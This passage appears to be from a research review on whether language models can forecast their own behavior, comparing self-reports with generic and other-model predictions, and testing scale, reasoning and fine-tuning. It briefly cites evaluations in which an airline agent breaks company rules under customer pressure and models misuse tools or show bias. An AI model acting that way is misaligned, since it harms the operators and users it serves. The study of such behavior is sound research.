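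They therefore also checked whether each model's answers fit its own behavior better than that of other models. Each model's forecasts from the exact questions correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and +0.25 with other models' behavior. They also showed each of six models its own measured rates and those of the others. Models predicted their own behavior from their own rates no better than they predicted other models' behavior from those models' rates (+0.24 against +0.25). Neither result depends on how models handle the generic question.

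One measure is consistent with some self-knowledge. After the researchers removed the part of a model's behavior that the average behavior of other models could predict, forecasts from exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the rest (interval +0.05 to +0.20). Most of that correlation came from the bias and user-pressure evaluations. But it may also reflect skill at reading the questions that the other models lack, rather than self-knowledge. For the basic self-report, the correlation was +0.04 and could easily have been zero.

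On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they forecast from a description and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. When asked about themselves, models often stated a policy ("I would not") instead of estimating a rate. In one comparison, 72% of individual self-reports based on a description were exactly 0. Asking "Would you keep all your points?" could similarly produce low estimates, since taking money from partners sounds bad, whereas asking about a model's test score encourages a high estimate.

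Unlike the correlation, the average error reflects this level. When models worked from a description, the error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic reports. With the exact questions, it was 23 for self-reports and 24 for generic ones. Using the other models' behavior as the prediction gave a smaller error of 18 points.

Whether a test like this can find self-knowledge depends on how much models differ. The researchers estimated the share of predictable behavior that is specific to a model as

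1 − (r / ceiling)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average of the others, and the ceiling is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 56%. It was only about 4% for accuracy on knowledge questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for whether the airline agent broke company rules when a customer pushed for it.

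Self-knowledge would help a model most in the airline test. Self-prediction from the exact materials scored +0.11, while the generic forecast and the behavior of other models both scored −0.09. That points toward self-knowledge, but each model faced only seven test situations, and with so few, the standard error for a true correlation near zero is about 0.4. Other models' answers about themselves also scored higher, at +0.24. The models saw only the opening of the conversation, so they had to forecast many turns ahead.

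### Size and reasoning under the same controls

Blandfort and Pawar tested the effect of scale by comparing six small and mid-size models with three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each leading model with reasoning off and with low-effort reasoning, which makes twelve entries. The comparison uses only the four evaluations in which a model answers questions without carrying out a long task, because several leading models never misbehaved in the harder scenarios.

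The leading models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The interval includes zero, but also a gain of 0.17, which is several times the average self-report score of +0.04. Before looking at the results, the researchers had planned to claim that scale brings no meaningful benefit only if the interval's upper end was below 0.05, so they dropped that claim. With exact questions, the leading models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32.

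They also plotted each entry's self-report score against its accuracy on 1,140 knowledge questions. More capable entries tended to have higher self-report scores (correlation +0.48), but the p-value was 0.12 and three of the models were counted twice. They say a larger group of models might reveal an effect if scale does improve self-prediction. For forecasts from exact questions, the correlation was only +0.04.

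Four of the six smaller models also reasoned at low effort, so this does not compare models with and without reasoning. The closest such comparison is each leading model with reasoning on and off, and the table shows how turning it on changed the correlation with behavior.

| Predictor | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | −0.16 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
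| The model about itself, with exact questions | −0.03 | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with exact questions | −0.05 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Other models' measured behavior | −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.06 |

Reasoning improved two of the three models' forecasts about themselves when they had the exact questions. It improved their forecasts about AI agents in general even more, with a gain that was larger by 0.20 for GPT-5.5 and 0.09 for DeepSeek. This suggests that reasoning helps these models work through the questions, whoever the forecast is about, rather than know themselves better.

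Reasoning also changed what the models did, so the forecasts in each column are of slightly different behavior. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 behaved less like the other models, which may be why the last row falls by 0.22. It also answered a question about misusing tools that it refused with reasoning off.

The parameters are the same in both settings, so these results describe a reasoning mode and aren't direct evidence about reasoning training. The researchers tried only low reasoning effort. More reasoning could improve self-prediction, or it could make the final choice harder to predict with a short forecast. In Naphade and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's quick forecasts did predict its reasoned answers, but that study had no generic question for comparison.

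### Training on the model's own record

If models lack self-knowledge because their training doesn't reward it, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models on records of each model's own behavior. They used sets of yes-or-no questions about a behavior, in which a model affirmed the behavior by answering yes to some questions and no to others. To measure each model's bias toward yes, they calculated how much more often it affirmed the behavior when that meant saying yes than when it meant saying no. This bias differs greatly between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants helps little in predicting it. They asked each model how many of 100 questions like the given examples it would answer with yes, and trained it on its own measured number.

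On 40 types of question held back from training, the models' forecasts of their own tendencies correlated with their behavior at −0.17 to +0.76 before training and about +0.7 to +0.95 afterwards. This shows that models can learn to predict themselves, but training also changed their behavior. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, by 0.27 on average, while Gemma 4 31B changed by only 0.05.

Training a model to predict its own behavior can change that behavior, which makes the prediction inaccurate. Suppose a model cooperates in 40% of prisoner's dilemmas, and a developer trains it to answer "40". If the training makes it cooperate 55% of the time, its answer describes its old behavior. The developer could repeat the measurement and training until the behavior stops changing. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round. They describe Llama as still partly reporting its old behavior, but their table lists a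 higher correlation with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74), so either the description or the column labels must be wrong.

The training helped a little on one of the nine evaluations, a test of demographic bias, which the training data didn't include. Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41, but the average behavior of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma, by 0.12, because fine-tuning had made Gemma more like them. The remaining 0.29 may be specific to Gemma. The same difference was 0.09 for Llama, 0.07 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was close to zero when the researchers trained Llama on properties of single answers, as Binder and colleagues had. They found no consistent gain across the other evaluations or with exact questions.

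### Whether models know what they know

Some evidence on self-knowledge doesn't rely on a model's self-reports. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed this approach from tests of animals, which can't describe their mental states. In his Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering a hard question or passing it to a teammate. A model with some sense of its own chances should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong.

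He tested 17 models on four question sets and compared their choices with their results on the same questions in an earlier test. He controlled for cues that any outsider could use, such as the topic and length of the question. For models that reveal their word probabilities, he also controlled for the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer. This guess works much like a generic forecast, although he didn't have a second model predict the first.

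Many models chose to answer more often when they would have been right, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed this pattern on all four sets. Newer and more capable models did better. Ackerman orders models by overall ability, which mixes size with newer training methods, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Personality also mattered, as GPT-5 was extremely reluctant to let its teammate answer, even when the teammate was better.

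For some of these models, the probability assigned to each possible answer is available. The uncertainty measured from these probabilities predicted the models' choices better, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Models seemed to do worse in thinking mode, but after reasoning they were almost always certain of one answer, so their uncertainty varied too little to correlate with much. Games in which a model always defects have a similar problem, because its choices don't vary.

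Ackerman's second game is closer to predicting a move. The model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, whether or not it was, and has to give a different one. It can't see the earlier answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told only that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. Recent models had modest success. Simpler strategies could explain the results for some models, but none that he tested explained the results for OpenAI's GPT models. Success in this game wasn't correlated with success in the other one, which suggests that estimating its chances of being right and anticipating its own answer are separate abilities in a model.

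### The same controls in the three games

A researcher could apply these controls to the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and the public goods game with existing methods. The researcher would write many versions of each game, varying the payoffs, partners, wording and number of rounds. Each model would play every version many times and, in separate conversations, predict how many times out of 100 it would make each move. The following outsiders would predict the same moves.

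| Outside predictor | What it has to go on | If the model beats it, this can't be the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that names the model's commonest move | The model's play in other versions | Repeatable play |
| A statistical rule | The model's moves in five to ten sample versions | A pattern that a short record reveals |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | The same game text | A generic forecast |
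| A different model of similar ability | The same game text, and the target's record | Solving the game again |
| A near twin, such as the same model trained from another random start | The same game text | Resemblance to similar models |

The statistical rule is the practical standard because anyone who can run the model a few times can build one. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, another model with a short record of the target's behavior beat the target's own forecasts. If a model can't predict its moves better than such a rule, there is no point in asking it to when running it a few times is possible. The near twin is a useful comparison only in versions of a game where it and the target play differently, because a copy that always makes the same moves can't predict them much worse than the original does.

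The self-question and the generic question have to be worded closely alike. In Blandfort and Pawar's test, the generic question beat the self-question by 0.08 when the description addressed the model as "you", but the difference vanished when they described the same situation in the third person. A game prompt normally says "you and another participant", so the researcher should test both second-person and third-person descriptions.

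To measure the effect of size, the researcher should compare models from one family with published sizes, like the Qwen models that Teo used. To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researcher needs versions of one model saved before and after that training, and should test each version with and without reasoning, both when it predicts and when it plays. The researcher should compare the models' self-advantage over each outsider, since raw accuracy could rise with size for any of the reasons in the table.

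The number of game versions determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. The standard error of a correlation r over n versions is roughly (1 − r²) / √(n − 1), which is 0.15 for r = 0.3 and 40 versions. Averaging over the three games lowers it to 0.08, and comparing a small model with a large one raises it to 0.12. The confidence interval for the difference would then be about ±0.23, wider than the one that left Blandfort and Pawar undecided about scale. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two models would take about 1,000 versions of each game. At 20 plays per version, that is 60,000 games per model, which is feasible with short answers but takes a lot of compute with long reasoning. Comparing the self-question with the generic question takes fewer versions, because both are used to forecast the same moves and share much of the noise.

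The researcher could also repeat Binder and colleagues' test of changed behavior by training a model to make lower ultimatum offers to one kind of partner, without asking it any questions about itself, and then finding other versions of the game in which its offers also dropped. The model should forecast the lower offers in those versions if it works out its own offer, but should keep forecasting an even split if it repeats what it has read about AI assistants.
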